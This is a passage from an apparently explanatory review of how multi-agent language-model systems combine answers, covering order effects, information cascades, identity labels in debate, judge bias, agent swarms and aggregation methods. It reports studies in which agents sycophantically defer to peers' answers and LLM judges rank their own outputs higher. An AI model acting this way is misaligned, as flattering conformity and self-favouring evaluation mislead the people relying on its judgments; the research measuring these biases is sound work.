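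If the first two agents both say "yes", the odds of "yes" are $(7/3)^2$, or about 5.4 to 1. A third agent whose evidence points to "no" divides these odds by 7/3, which still leaves a 70% chance of "yes". The third agent therefore says "yes" whatever its evidence, so the fourth agent learns nothing from its choice. The fourth agent and every later agent are in the same position.

If the first two disagree, their evidence cancels out and the third agent starts afresh. The group therefore locks in once one answer leads by two, as in a MAKER vote with a required lead of two. The probability of locking into the wrong answer is

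$$\frac{0.3^2}{0.7^2+0.3^2}=\frac{0.09}{0.58}\approx 16\%.$$

Two matching choices in a row don't always make the next agent ignore its own evidence. After (yes, no, no), "no" leads by only one, so a fourth agent with evidence for "yes" faces a tie and follows its own evidence.

In the 1992 model, undecided agents toss a coin instead. A second agent may then copy the first by chance, and the third can't tell this from real confirmation. With evidence of accuracy $p$, the probability of ending in the right cascade is

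$$\frac{p(p+1)}{2(1-p+p^2)}.$$

At $p=0.7$ this is 75%, so the group locks into the wrong answer 25% of the time. The group therefore does better when undecided agents follow their own evidence, although this doesn't change those agents' own accuracy.

The longer the chain, the more accuracy it loses compared with a vote on private judgments. In the version without coin tosses, the fourth agent is right 78.4% of the time, the same as a vote of four that breaks ties at random. The fifth is right 81.9% of the time, compared with 83.7% for a vote of five, and the tenth 84.0%, compared with 90.1% for a vote of ten. Adding more agents would bring the vote close to 100%, but the chain never gets above 84.5%.

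A cascade of this kind therefore can't make a committee of four less accurate than a vote. It also requires private evidence, but the credit agents all read the same application, and they pass on their reasons as well as their decisions. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) explains that if agents can see all the earlier evidence, the evidence accumulates and they eventually settle on the right answer. The lock-in that Bajaj and colleagues describe looks more like deference to an earlier report than a cascade.

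A proper test would give each agent evidence of known strength, as *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) does. In one task, a language model sees a symptom that points to one of two diagnoses with 66.7% accuracy, along with the opinions of one to three clinicians who are each as accurate as the symptom. If the opinions are independent, the model should be undecided when one clinician contradicts its symptom and should adopt the clinicians' diagnosis when two do. Adopting a single clinician's diagnosis every time would be excessive deference.

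### A judge that approved almost everyone

Bajaj and colleagues conclude that the parallel design eliminates the order effect because it has no speaking order. But its judge still reads four reports in some sequence, and because the researchers ran the design only once per model, they would not have noticed any position bias in the judge.

With the small model, the parallel committee approved 98.3% of applications, and the chain approved about 81% on average. The committee approved 95% of applicants with low credit scores and all the others. The chain distinguished more between applicants, approving on average 73% of those with low scores and 88% of those with high ones. A committee that approves everyone passes a common test of fairness because it approves all ethnic groups at the same rate, but its decisions are useless to a lender.

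Bajaj and colleagues blame the judge, which they say tended to approve when the four roles disagreed. They don't report the result of simply counting the same four decisions, so the roles may have contributed too. A program could, for example, require three of the four roles to approve, and its records would show whether the roles or the judge had been too lenient.

Llama 70B didn't have this problem. Its parallel committee approved 75% of applicants with low scores and 90% of those with high scores.

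### Structure or model?

These results don't support the claim that structure matters more than model size. Moving Llama 70B from the chain to the parallel design changed its average approval rate by 1.4 points, from 83.1% to 81.7%. Replacing it with the small model in the parallel design changed the rate by 16.6 points. Within the chain, however, order matters more than model size. The two models' averages are within about two points of each other, but changing the order can make a difference of 59 points.

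Bajaj and colleagues also claim that sensitivity to order persists or grows with model size. It persists, but the gap for the large models is just over a third of the gap for the small one. Three models, all from 2024, are too few to establish a trend in either direction. The claim about alignment is untested because no experiment compares models with more and less safety training.

Newer models offer more evidence about size, though on a different task. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had 13 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, recommend songs. Each agent chose four of 48 new songs by title, read the lyrics and decided which ones to recommend. Some agents could also see how many earlier agents had recommended each song. For each model, the researchers ran eight separate groups of 720 agents with the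 songs ranked by these counts, eight with the counts shown but the songs in random order, and one larger group without counts.

For all 13 models, when songs were ranked by count, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later popularity better than the songs' appeal to agents who saw no counts did. But models with higher scores on a general capability index strayed less from independent judgment (rank correlation −0.85), which contradicts the idea that more capable models herd more. GPT-5 strayed about as far as people had in a similar experiment with music downloads, and Gemma 3 4B strayed more than eight times as far.

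However, more capable models didn't reliably correct a bad start. In 15 of the 16 human groups, later choices moved closer to the songs' independent appeal, while in the model groups with ranked songs, the average change was close to zero. The comparison is rough because people listened to the music and the models only read lyrics. Choosing a song also has no right answer, so the experiment measures influence rather than error.

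How agents learn about each other's choices may also matter. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) re-examined an experiment in which a model reads how many others chose each answer. When the model instead had to infer the others' opinions from a round-table discussion, herding decreased and in some versions disappeared. The paper suggests that explicit counts remind models of classic psychology experiments. The credit agents read full reports, so findings about counts may not apply to them.

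*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) shows why it is hard to say whether structure or model matters more. It measures how likely an agent is to share a post, depending on how many of the accounts it follows have already shared it. An agent almost never shares a post when 2 of the 10 accounts it follows have shared it, but does so far more often when 20 of 100 have. Combined with a description of the network, these measurements predict how far posts spread in full simulations.

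Tests of a single agent can therefore reveal a lot about a group, provided they include what the agent would see from the others. For the credit committee, a tester could give the Risk Manager the same application three times (alone, after an approval, and after a denial) and record how often its decision changes.

### When a later agent needs the earlier work

Some jobs have to be done in turn. A tester needs the programmer's code, and an editor needs a draft. In these cases, the order reflects what each agent needs to know, and an aggregator that ignored it would lose information.

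The last place in such a chain can matter as much as the first. *Everyone Contributes!* (2025) had three small models, from the Qwen, LLaMA and Smol families, work on questions one after another. When each had only partial access to the earlier work, accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test was 48% and 56% in the two orders that ended with Smol, the smallest model, because no later agent could correct its mistakes. Accuracy was 74–78% in the other four orders. On mathematics problems, it was 66–71% with Smol last and 91–95% otherwise.

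Speaking in turn can also improve answers when every agent could have worked alone. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) combined one stronger model with two copies of a weaker one, using ten pairs of models. The three spoke in a fixed order for four rounds, and the group's answer was the majority of their final answers. On multiple-choice questions from four tests, the weaker models alone were right 41.3% of the time and the stronger ones 62.3%. The groups were right 66.4% of the time when the stronger model spoke last and 68.8% when it spoke first.

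Both orders therefore beat the stronger model alone. But a debate takes twelve turns, and the stronger model answers only once in this comparison. It might have achieved some of the same gain by answering several times or reasoning for longer.

Order affected influence more than accuracy. On questions where the two models had disagreed beforehand and the group chose one of their answers, it chose the stronger model's answer 79.8% of the time when that model spoke first and 58.8% when it spoke last.

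Cascade theory gives a reason for the opposite order. If the first agent's evidence is right 71% of the time and everyone else's is right 70% of the time, every later agent should defer to the first. The chain is then right 71% of the time, compared with almost 84.5% for a long chain in which every agent's evidence is right 70% of the time. According to the 2021 review by Bikhchandani and colleagues, judges in the ancient Jewish high court voted in inverse order of seniority, which reduced the senior judges' influence on the rest.

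This advice assumes that a well-informed agent who speaks last will give its evidence enough weight. The stronger models in the debates apparently didn't. When Xu and colleagues told the stronger model to be less agreeable, its influence as the last speaker rose by 9.6 points and the group's accuracy by 1.6. Making the weaker models more agreeable as well increased the stronger model's influence further but lowered accuracy from 68.1% to 67.2%, evidently because the weaker models had useful contributions that were lost when they deferred too much.

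### Private judgments before discussion

An orchestrator can limit the first speaker's influence and still keep the benefits of discussion by collecting and saving every agent's decision and reasons before any agent sees another's report. The agents can then read each other's reasons and revise their decisions. If four agents split two to two in private and later all agree, the saved answers show that the discussion produced the agreement, and the orchestrator can check which argument changed the decisions.

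*Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) uses a procedure of this kind. Each agent first answers a multiple-choice question alone. In every later round, it sees its own previous answer and that of one neighbour, and reconsiders. In the paper's example, the probability that the agents gave to the correct answer rose above the highest value any of them had started with, which averaging their initial beliefs could not achieve. Such rises in confidence would be a benefit only if they happened more often for right answers than for wrong ones.

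The agents can make their private judgments at the same time, so this step needn't take longer than a single answer. A discussion afterwards requires more calls, but the orchestrator can skip it and count the private decisions instead.

An agent that must build on another's work can still form part of its judgment before seeing the other agent's conclusions. For example, a reviewer has to see the programmer's code, but it can assess the code before reading the programmer's claim that it is safe.

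## Debate with and without labels on who said what

If agents revise their answers at the same time, none of them goes first, but each can still distinguish its own answer from the others. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, measured how this distinction affects multi-agent debate, in which several language models answer a question, read each other's answers, revise their own and settle the final answer by majority vote.

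In the main experiment, five copies of one model debated as agents, and each read the reasoning and answer of one other agent, its peer. The standard prompt introduced the agent's own earlier text as its most recent opinion and the peer's text as another agent's opinion. Such headings are identity labels, text that tells a model who produced a report. The researchers then repeated the debates with both texts under neutral headings, "Agent Opinion 1" and "Agent Opinion 2".

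One question described a baby who had watery diarrhoea after an intestinal infection and drank cow's-milk formula. One agent, a copy of Llama 3.1 8B, gave the right answer, a temporary inability to digest milk sugar. Its peer also blamed milk sugar in its reasoning but then chose fructose intolerance. With labels, the first agent repeated its reasons for the right answer, mentioned the other agent's opinion and switched to fructose intolerance. Without labels, it compared the two texts and kept the right answer.

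### Conformity and obstinacy

Choi and colleagues look only at cases where an agent and its peer disagreed. Conformity is the probability that the agent then moves to the peer's answer, and obstinacy is the probability that it keeps its own. If $y_i$ is the agent's earlier answer, $y_j$ the peer's and $y_i'$ the agent's revised answer, then

$$\text{conformity}=P(y_i'=y_j\mid y_i\neq y_j),\qquad \text{obstinacy}=P(y_i'=y_i\mid y_i\neq y_j).$$

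The two don't have to add up to 1, because an agent can also switch to a third answer.

High conformity doesn't prove bias. An agent that was unsure of its answer may have found the peer's more convincing. To separate the two explanations, the researchers model an agent's beliefs as an amount of "mass" on each option. On average, the agent chooses an option with a probability equal to its share of the total mass. Reading the two earlier answers adds mass $w_i$ to the agent's own answer and $w_j$ to the peer's. If the agent started with mass $\alpha_i$ on its own answer and $\alpha_j$ on the peer's, and the total after the update is $T$, the gap between conformity and obstinacy is

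$$\frac{\alpha_j+w_j}{T}-\frac{\alpha_i+w_i}{T}=\underbrace{\frac{\alpha_j-\alpha_i}{T}}_{\text{belief}}+\underbrace{\frac{w_j-w_i}{T}}_{\text{identity}}.$$

Suppose an agent has a mass of 3 on its own answer, 2 on the peer's and none on any other. It gives its own answer a weight of 1 and the peer's a weight of 4. Adding the weights gives masses of 4 and 6, so obstinacy is 0.4, conformity is 0.6 and the gap is 0.2. The belief term is (2 − 3)/10 = −0.1 and the identity term is (4 − 1)/10 = 0.3. The agent believed more in its own answer, but the extra weight it gave the peer's answer was larger than that difference in belief.

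Nobody can observe these masses and weights directly, so the researchers subtract the gap without labels from the gap with them and call the result the identity bias coefficient. A positive value means that labels push agents towards their peers, which the researchers call sycophancy, and a negative value means a push towards their own answers. The coefficient equals the identity term only if removing the labels leaves the total weight unchanged. In the example, if both answers had a weight of 2.5 without labels, the total would stay the same, the gap would be −0.1 and the coefficient would be 0.3, which is the identity term. If both weights fell to 1 instead, the total would be 7, the gap −0.14 and the coefficient 0.34.

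Without labels, the gap should be zero on average for copies of one model, even if the belief model is wrong. Two copies that disagree read the same two texts, with nothing to show which copy wrote which, so the answer the texts lead them to is the peer's as often as the agent's own.

### Twenty tests with the labels removed

Choi and colleagues tested five models on 198 graduate-level science questions (GPQA), 272 medical questions from MMLU, 300 sentence completions (HellaSwag) and 300 school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The table shows conformity minus obstinacy after one round of debate, first with labels and then without.

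| Model | GPQA | MMLU medicine | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.124 → 0.026 | 0.151 → −0.157 | 0.261 → 0.009 | 0.169 → 0.089 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.005 → −0.082 | −0.082 → −0.067 | 0.036 → −0.064 | −0.302 → −0.157 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.392 → 0.061 | 0.435 → 0.027 | 0.507 → −0.032 | 0.124 → −0.096 |
| Qwen-32B | 0.298 → 0.036 | 0.608 → 0.024 | 0.392 → 0.081 | 0.036 → −0.054 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.040 → −0.036 | 0.236 → 0.036 | 0.180 → −0.069 | 0.190 → 0.111 |

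The identity bias coefficient was positive in 18 of the 20 cases. With labels, Qwen-32B on medicine switched to the peer's answer in 80% of disagreements and kept its own in 19%. Without labels, it switched in 51% and kept its own in 49%. The gap between the two rates fell from 0.608 to 0.024, the largest fall of any case.

Mistral-7B on GSM8K was the clearest exception. With labels, it kept its own answer 53.5% of the time and took the peer's 23.3% of the time. Removing the labels cut the gap from 30.2 to 15.7 percentage points, still in favor of its own answer.

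That remainder and the one for Llama on medicine are puzzling, because both should be close to zero. Chance may explain some of this, since copies of a good model seldom disagree and so there are few cases to measure. For example, the published figures for Qwen-32B on GSM8K are consistent with as few as 55 disagreements. In that case, removing the labels would have led three fewer agents to switch to the peer's answer and two more to keep their own, too few to show a bias. The remainder also inflates some coefficients. About half of Llama's coefficient of 0.307 on medicine comes from the gap of −0.157 without labels.

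A more serious problem is that the prompt without labels also changed the order of the answers. In the standard prompt, the agent's own answer always came first and the peer's came last, just before the instructions. Without labels, the order was random. Some of the apparent deference to peers could therefore be position bias, in this case a preference for the text read last. In the standard prompt, the instruction to consider "these agents' opinions" could also be read as meaning only the peer's. A third set of debates, with labels but in random order, would show how much of the effect comes from the labels.

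When the researchers gave the copies different personas, such as doctor, programmer and psychologist, the coefficient on medicine was smaller for all three models tested. For Qwen-32B, it was 0.390 instead of 0.584. The coefficient was larger in a second round of debate than in the first. With four disagreeing peers instead of one, it fell for Qwen-7B on every benchmark, although the paper's main text says that bias can compound as peers are added. Four opponents who agree with each other may be persuasive with or without labels.

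### Less bias but similar accuracy

Removing the labels left accuracy largely unchanged when Choi and colleagues tested the two Qwen models and GPT-OSS-20B on all four benchmarks.

Conformity can change completely without affecting accuracy. Suppose one of two copies is right and the other is wrong. One copy will be right afterwards whether each always adopts the other's answer or each always keeps its own, although the gap between conformity and obstinacy is 1 in the first case and −1 in the second. Debate improves accuracy only if the wrong copy switches more often than the right one.

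The researchers found that, for Qwen-32B on medicine, removing the labels made agents 64.3% less likely to abandon a right answer for a peer's wrong one and 14.9% less likely to replace a wrong answer with a peer's right one. This should have produced more right answers among the agents that disagreed. But such disagreements may be rare (the published figures are consistent with 125 in 1,360 pairings), and the final vote of five already corrects many individual mistakes.

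Choi and colleagues also prove that, in their belief model, removing labels can't be expected to raise accuracy. If every copy gives the right answer with probability 0.6, then on average 60% of the evidence an agent reads supports that answer, so its average belief in that answer stays at 0.6 whatever the weights. The proof covers this average belief but not the result of the vote. It also treats every answer as a bare vote, so a sound argument is no more persuasive than a flawed one. Because the main reason to hold a debate is to exchange arguments, the proof doesn't rule out a benefit in practice.

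Removing labels can also do harm. The researchers examined five cases in which Llama 3.1 8B kept a correct answer with labels but lost it without them. In four, the agent weighed the responses equally and chose the wrong answer. In the fifth, it wrote at such length that it never gave a final answer.

### Judges that favour their own answers

Many systems use a language model to rank finished answers, some of which it may have written itself. Models tend to favour their own answers, a bias called self-preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 questions from practising doctors. The same models then ranked all eight answers to each question, which were shown in random order and without model names.

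The researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven models gave it. If the others put an answer in fourth place on average and its own model puts it in second, the bias is two places. Every judge ranks the same text, so a model doesn't appear biased merely because it writes good answers. All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. On a subset of 200 questions, revealing the names reduced the bias by only 0.094 places.

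Hiding names is therefore not enough to make a judge impartial. But the result doesn't prove that the judges recognised their own work. A model that treats references as important will probably include them in its own answers and reward them in other models' answers, so it would rank its own answers highly even without knowing who wrote them.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed differences in writing style by having ten models each choose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, 30 times. The models then scored all the selections on a seven-point scale, and seven gave their own selections higher average scores. The difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for the quality of each model's selections and the severity of each judge, and excluded two judges that barely distinguished between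 selections. On every criterion, at least 81% of each excluded judge's ratings fell on two adjacent scores.

In a follow-up test with labels, each judge scored selections that it had previously rated about equally. Each selection carried the label "your own selection" or "another language model", and half of these labels were false. The "own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points compared with the "other" label, whereas the true source made no significant difference. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. In a second labelling test, which used research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points out of 10 but lowered scores for feasibility.

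These judges favoured work labelled as their own, while most of the agents in the debates favoured their peers' answers. The tasks may explain the difference, because a judge rates a text and a debater reconsiders its answer in light of other opinions. No fixed correction would work for both, so an orchestrator would have to measure the bias in each setting or leave out the labels.

### Deference to well-known names

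Labels that name a model can also let the model's reputation affect how its output is judged. *BiasScope* (2026) lists this as a known bias, in which a judge rates the same content differently when it is attributed to a famous model such as GPT-4 than when it is anonymous.

Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write ten short blog posts. The three models then judged the posts without names, with the right names and with two sets of wrong names. Posts generally did better under the name "Claude" and worse under "Gemini". Claude chose its own post as best 46.7% of the time without names, 60% with the right names and 18.5% when its posts carried Gemini's name. Gemini chose its own post 45.3% of the time without names but only 11.3% with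 the right names. Scores for specific qualities such as coherence changed much less, by at most 12 percentage points.

The study used only 30 posts and three judges, so it can't establish a general ranking of names. Popov (2026) found a less regular pattern in *Same Text, Different Filename*, where he changed only the name of the file that three leading models were judging. Filenames that referred to a person led to higher scores than filenames without a label. But the judges showed no consistent preference for their own name or a rival's, and the size and direction of the effect varied with the document.

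The effect of names may also depend on the judge's size. *UDA* (2025) cites earlier work by Koo and colleagues in which real names reduced self-preference in large models and increased it in small ones. An orchestrator that keeps names visible would therefore have to test its own judge with the names it uses.

### Recognising a report without its label

Removing a label has little effect if a model can tell from the writing who produced a report. The evidence that models can do this is mixed. In *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026), Claude correctly identified 79.1% of its own political analyses, 62.2% of GPT's and 43.6% of Mistral's, while Llama 3.3 70B did little better than chance. But *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) found that a similar model, Llama 3.1 70B, could distinguish its own text from that of people and other models with high accuracy, even when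 given only a sentence or two.

*From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) reports that models recognise their own writing much better when they see it beside someone else's than when they see it alone. A debate prompt usually shows both texts together, which makes recognition easier. However, some apparent recognition depends on superficial cues such as length. *Style, Not Self* (2026) cites one study in which Llama 3 8B largely lost this ability when the texts were of similar length, and another that found no consistent self-recognition across ten models.

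None of this undermines the main results of Choi and colleagues, because copies of one model write in the same style. An agent can recognise its own model's text, but not which copy wrote it. Their agents with different personas also ran on a single model, so the experiments don't show whether removing labels works in a debate between models from different developers.

In such a debate, an orchestrator could have another model rewrite every report in a uniform style. Chae and colleagues did this with the research proposals, using a model that wasn't one of the judges. *Style, Not Self* notes that paraphrasing makes authors harder to identify but leaves traces of the paraphraser's own style, so the rewriting model shouldn't take part in the debate. Rewriting can also introduce errors or remove an important detail.

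Even perfectly hiding who wrote each answer wouldn't remove a judge's preference for certain kinds of answer. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes evidence that judges also favour other models from their own family, and models that behave like them. Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of judges from several families. In their test, a model judging alone raises its own answer by the full 1.22 places. In a panel of eight that includes one judge from each competing model, the same bias moves an answer's average rank by about 0.15 places. If every judge were equally biased, each model would gain the same amount and the final ranking would be fair, but the size of the bias varied considerably between judges.

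### When a name carries useful information

Hiding names prevents debaters from taking differences in skill into account, as a weighted vote does. Suppose A is right 90% of the time and B 60%, independently, on yes-or-no questions. If the names are hidden and the arguments are equally convincing, an agent can only guess when the two disagree, so it is right 75% of the time overall. An agent that knows the names can always side with A and be right 90% of the time. The difference between the weights $w_i$ and $w_j$ would then reflect a real difference in skill rather than bias.

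Choi and colleagues acknowledge that identity can be informative, and they tested whether removing labels stopped Qwen-7B agents from learning from a "doctor" on the medical questions. Agents switched to the doctor's answer in 52% of disagreements when labels were shown and 35% when they were removed. For a general "assistant", the figures were 64% and 43%, so both rates fell by about a third. The test reveals little about real experts, because the doctor was the same model with a different instruction, and both personas were right about 80% of the time when they answered alone. The samples may also have been small, since the percentages would fit as few as 23 disagreements with the doctor and 14 with the assistant.

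In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) used teams of four models with real differences in skill. Each team discussed a question for four rounds and then voted. In some runs, the researchers told the team which member had the most expertise on that question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 100 questions from each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Expert not named | Expert named | Best single model | At least one model right |
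|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86 | 86 | 86.5 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 76 | 83 | 78 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA | 51 | 60 | 52 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 28 | 36 | 29 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 63 | 75 | 73.5 | 79 |

Naming the expert raised accuracy by 7 to 12 points on four of the five benchmarks. An orchestrator would likely gain less in practice, because the researchers used the answer key to choose the expert. If any member could answer the question correctly, they named one that could. A team that always copied the named expert would have matched the last column, but none did.

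The same problem appeared in a task where teams ranked 15 items by their usefulness for survival on the Moon. One agent had NASA's expert reasoning. The teams' errors were 79% larger than the expert's when they didn't know who the expert was and 82% larger when they did. The difference between these two figures is well within the margin of error. Pappu and colleagues found that the other agents often proposed compromises between the expert's ranking and their own, and that teams where this happened more often did worse.

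An orchestrator can hide names from the debaters during the discussion and restore them for the final count, where a program weights each vote by the model's track record. While the names are hidden, the orchestrator can still check who sent each report.

Sometimes debaters need to know something about a report's source. If two agents disagree about a bug and only one has run the program, the others should know that. The orchestrator can take this fact from its own logs and attach it to the report in place of the agent's name.

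## Agent swarms whose members do different parts of a job

So far, the reporters have mostly answered the same question. An orchestrator can also split a job and give each subagent a different part. Developers often call such a group a swarm. Suppose three subagents each check a different file of a program for errors.

| Worker | File | Report |
|---|---|---|
| A | login | no errors found |
| B | payments | crashes on empty input |
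| C | search | no errors found |

### Task labels and worker names

"No errors found" is of little use unless the orchestrator knows which file it refers to. If the first two reports are swapped but the file names are not, the orchestrator will repair the login file and leave the crash in payments. Swapping only the workers' names doesn't change which file it repairs. The file name is a task label and part of the report's content, while the worker's name is separate information that may not matter.

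With a single question, a test for anonymity could move the reports and leave the names in place. Here that would also separate the reports from their tasks, so only the names should move. If $a_i$ is the worker, $t_i$ the task and $r_i$ the report, an anonymous aggregator satisfies

$$f\big((a_1,t_1,r_1),\dots,(a_n,t_n,r_n)\big)=f\big((a_{\sigma(1)},t_1,r_1),\dots,(a_{\sigma(n)},t_n,r_n)\big).$$

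The simplest aggregator of this kind is a table with one row per file. It is order-invariant, because a report goes into the same row whether it arrives early or late. It also shows which files have no report. If C crashes and A reports twice on the login file, the orchestrator still has three reports, two of them "no errors found". Counting them wouldn't reveal that the search report is missing, but the table would have an empty row for it.

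Subagents' names matter when the subagents differ. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin et al., 2026) describes each subagent by its role, model, tools and instructions. The role and instructions are part of the task, but the model and tools affect how strong a report is as evidence. For example, "no errors found" is weaker evidence from a subagent that couldn't run the program. A name can also show that the same subagent checked ten files, so a single misunderstanding may have caused errors in all ten reports.

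### Kimi K2.5 and its trained orchestrator

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, released in early 2026, decides how to split a job. Its orchestrator creates subagents as needed and runs them in parallel (Kimi Team, 2026, *Kimi K2.5*). The launch post on the Kimi website gives "AI Researcher", "Physics Researcher" and "Fact Checker" as examples. These names label tasks rather than distinct workers, because in training the subagents run on saved versions of the same model.

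Training changes only the orchestrator and leaves the subagents frozen. A right final answer doesn't prove that every subagent did well, and a wrong one doesn't prove that they all failed, so it would be hard to tell which subagents to reward. The training method therefore treats whatever a subagent returns as an observation, much like the result of a web search, and rewards the orchestrator for what it does with it. The reward is

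$$\lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}}+\lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}}+r_{\text{perf}}.$$

The first term rewards starting subagents, because orchestrators otherwise tend to do everything themselves. That term alone would encourage starting subagents for no purpose, so the second rewards subtasks that the subagents complete. The last term measures success on the whole job. Both $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ shrink to zero during training, after which only the last term counts.

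The Kimi Team limit the orchestrator's time by counting "critical steps":

$$\sum_t\Big(S_{\text{main}}^{(t)}+\max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}\Big),$$

where $t$ numbers the stages of the job, $S_{\text{main}}$ is the orchestrator's own steps and $S_{\text{sub},i}$ those of subagent $i$. Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to start three subagents, which need 10, 12 and 30 steps. The stage costs 1 + 30 = 31 critical steps. Splitting the longest subtask into two halves of 15 steps reduces this to 16, but adding a subagent that repeats the 10-step subtask changes nothing. The maximum doesn't depend on which subagent is slowest, so the subagents within a stage are interchangeable. The stages themselves have an order, since a later one can use earlier results.

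According to the launch post, the swarm can have up to 100 subagents and make up to 1,500 tool calls. On WideSearch, a test that requires collecting many facts from the web, the Kimi Team report that the swarm was up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent, and that the score for finding the right items rose from 72.8% to 79.0%. According to the launch post, the swarm also cut running time by 80% in the company's internal tests.

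On BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find online, *Kimi K2.5* scored 60.6% as a single agent and 78.4% as a swarm, according to its model card. But a single agent that cleared its context when it became too long scored 74.9%, gaining 14.3 of the swarm's 17.8 extra points. Each subagent in the swarm also starts with a short context, which may explain much of the swarm's advantage.

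These are the company's own figures, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that Moonshot hasn't published enough to reproduce the training. Gao and colleagues ran an independent test of ten models as orchestrators on 400 jobs of eight kinds. All ten chose their subagents from the same pool of models, and none could use tools or solve the job alone.

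Kimi K2.5 kept the most subagents running at once, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number. Kimi's average accuracy was 32.8%, the second lowest, compared with 50.5% for GPT-5.4. It did better at assigning subtasks, coming second on two of the three kinds of job that tested this. These results don't refute Moonshot's figures, because Kimi had to work in an unfamiliar system with subagents that ran on other companies' models.

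Gao and colleagues also had a language model grade how well each orchestrator split the job, assigned the parts and combined the results. Combining consistently scored lowest, and weaker models had particular trouble with it.

### AggAgent searches the records of several attempts

Combining outputs is also difficult when every agent attempts the whole job. A research agent may make a hundred searches and page visits before it answers, and the records of eight such attempts are too long for one prompt. The final answers alone would fit, but they leave out the evidence.

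*Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Lee, Yen and colleagues, 2026) proposes AggAgent, an aggregator that looks things up in the records of the attempts. It starts with the question and a few statistics about each attempt, such as its length. Its four tools retrieve the final answers, search an attempt for keywords, read a range of steps in full, and submit the combined answer. AggAgent typically compares the answers first, then searches the records to check the points where they differ.

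The researchers tested AggAgent on six benchmarks, four that required finding answers and two that required long reports. Three models each made eight attempts at every task and then combined their own attempts. The table shows the average score over the six benchmarks.

| Method | GLM-4.7-Flash | Qwen3.5-122B | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 30.0 | 40.2 | 44.0 |
| Majority vote | 32.8 | 43.4 | 47.8 |
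| Attempt with the fewest tool calls | 34.7 | 45.8 | 48.0 |
| Vote weighted by stated confidence | 37.6 | 46.2 | 50.6 |
| Most confident attempt | 39.0 | 49.8 | 52.8 |
| Model reads a summary of each attempt | 41.2 | 51.7 | 53.9 |
| Model reads all final answers | 42.6 | 52.8 | 54.9 |
| AggAgent | 47.9 | 55.8 | 57.3 |

The averages understate how well the two voting methods perform. Neither method can combine long reports or lists of answers, so for three benchmarks the averages use the score of a single attempt.

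AggAgent had the highest score in all 18 combinations of model and benchmark, but many of the margins were small. With GLM, AggAgent beat reading all the final answers by one question out of 150 on one search benchmark. Its advantage over that method was clearest on long reports, where GLM gained about 10 points, compared with about 3 on the search tasks. AggAgent added 5.7% to the cost of the eight attempts, compared with 3.7% for reading the final answers and 41% for summarising every attempt.

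AggAgent works without the attempts' private reasoning. When Lee and colleagues hid that reasoning and left only the tool calls and their results, AggAgent's averages fell by 2.8, 1.3 and 0.03 points, but it still beat every other method.

AggAgent is a language model that reads a numbered list, so position bias may affect it too. An orchestrator could shuffle the attempts before each run, but it would need to keep the steps within each attempt in order, because a claim in step 40 may correct one in step 12.

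### What combining copies can add

AggAgent can write a new answer, whereas a vote always returns one of the answers it receives. Lee and colleagues also tried a version that had to pick the best attempt and return its answer unchanged. This version was competitive on some search tasks but much worse on long reports, where different attempts contained different good parts.

A combined answer can be right even when every attempt was wrong. On one benchmark, MiniMax-M2.5 combined attempts by the weaker GLM-4.7-Flash and answered more questions correctly than GLM had answered correctly at least once in eight attempts. Some of this may have come from MiniMax's own knowledge rather than from combining.

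Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026), in *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, ask when combining copies of one model can produce an output that no prompt could get from a single copy. In their theory, an output is a list of amounts, such as the number of papers of each kind in a reference list. A prompt rewards broad features of the output, and the model returns the output that scores best within its length limit and abilities. They find three ways combining can help, and reference lists can illustrate each.

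The first, feasibility expansion, overcomes a limit on what the model can do. Suppose a model can't list real papers without inventing at least as many. One copy lists ten real papers and ten inventions, and a second copy, with a different prompt, lists the same ten real papers and ten other inventions. Keeping only the papers on both lists leaves the ten real ones. With two kinds of invention and then real papers as the three amounts, the calculation is

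$$\min\{(1,0,1),\,(0,1,1)\}=(0,0,1),$$

where the minimum applies to each amount separately. This fails if both copies invent the same papers, which is a real risk with copies of one model.

Support expansion overcomes a limit on what a prompt can express. Suppose a designer wants a list that is half economics and half computer science, with no papers that mix the two. The prompt can only reward "economics" and "computer science", and a mixed paper counts 0.6 towards each. The desired list scores 0.5 on each, but a list of only mixed papers scores 0.6 on each, so a single copy never returns the desired list. The designer can ask one copy for economics and another for computer science, then combine half of each list.

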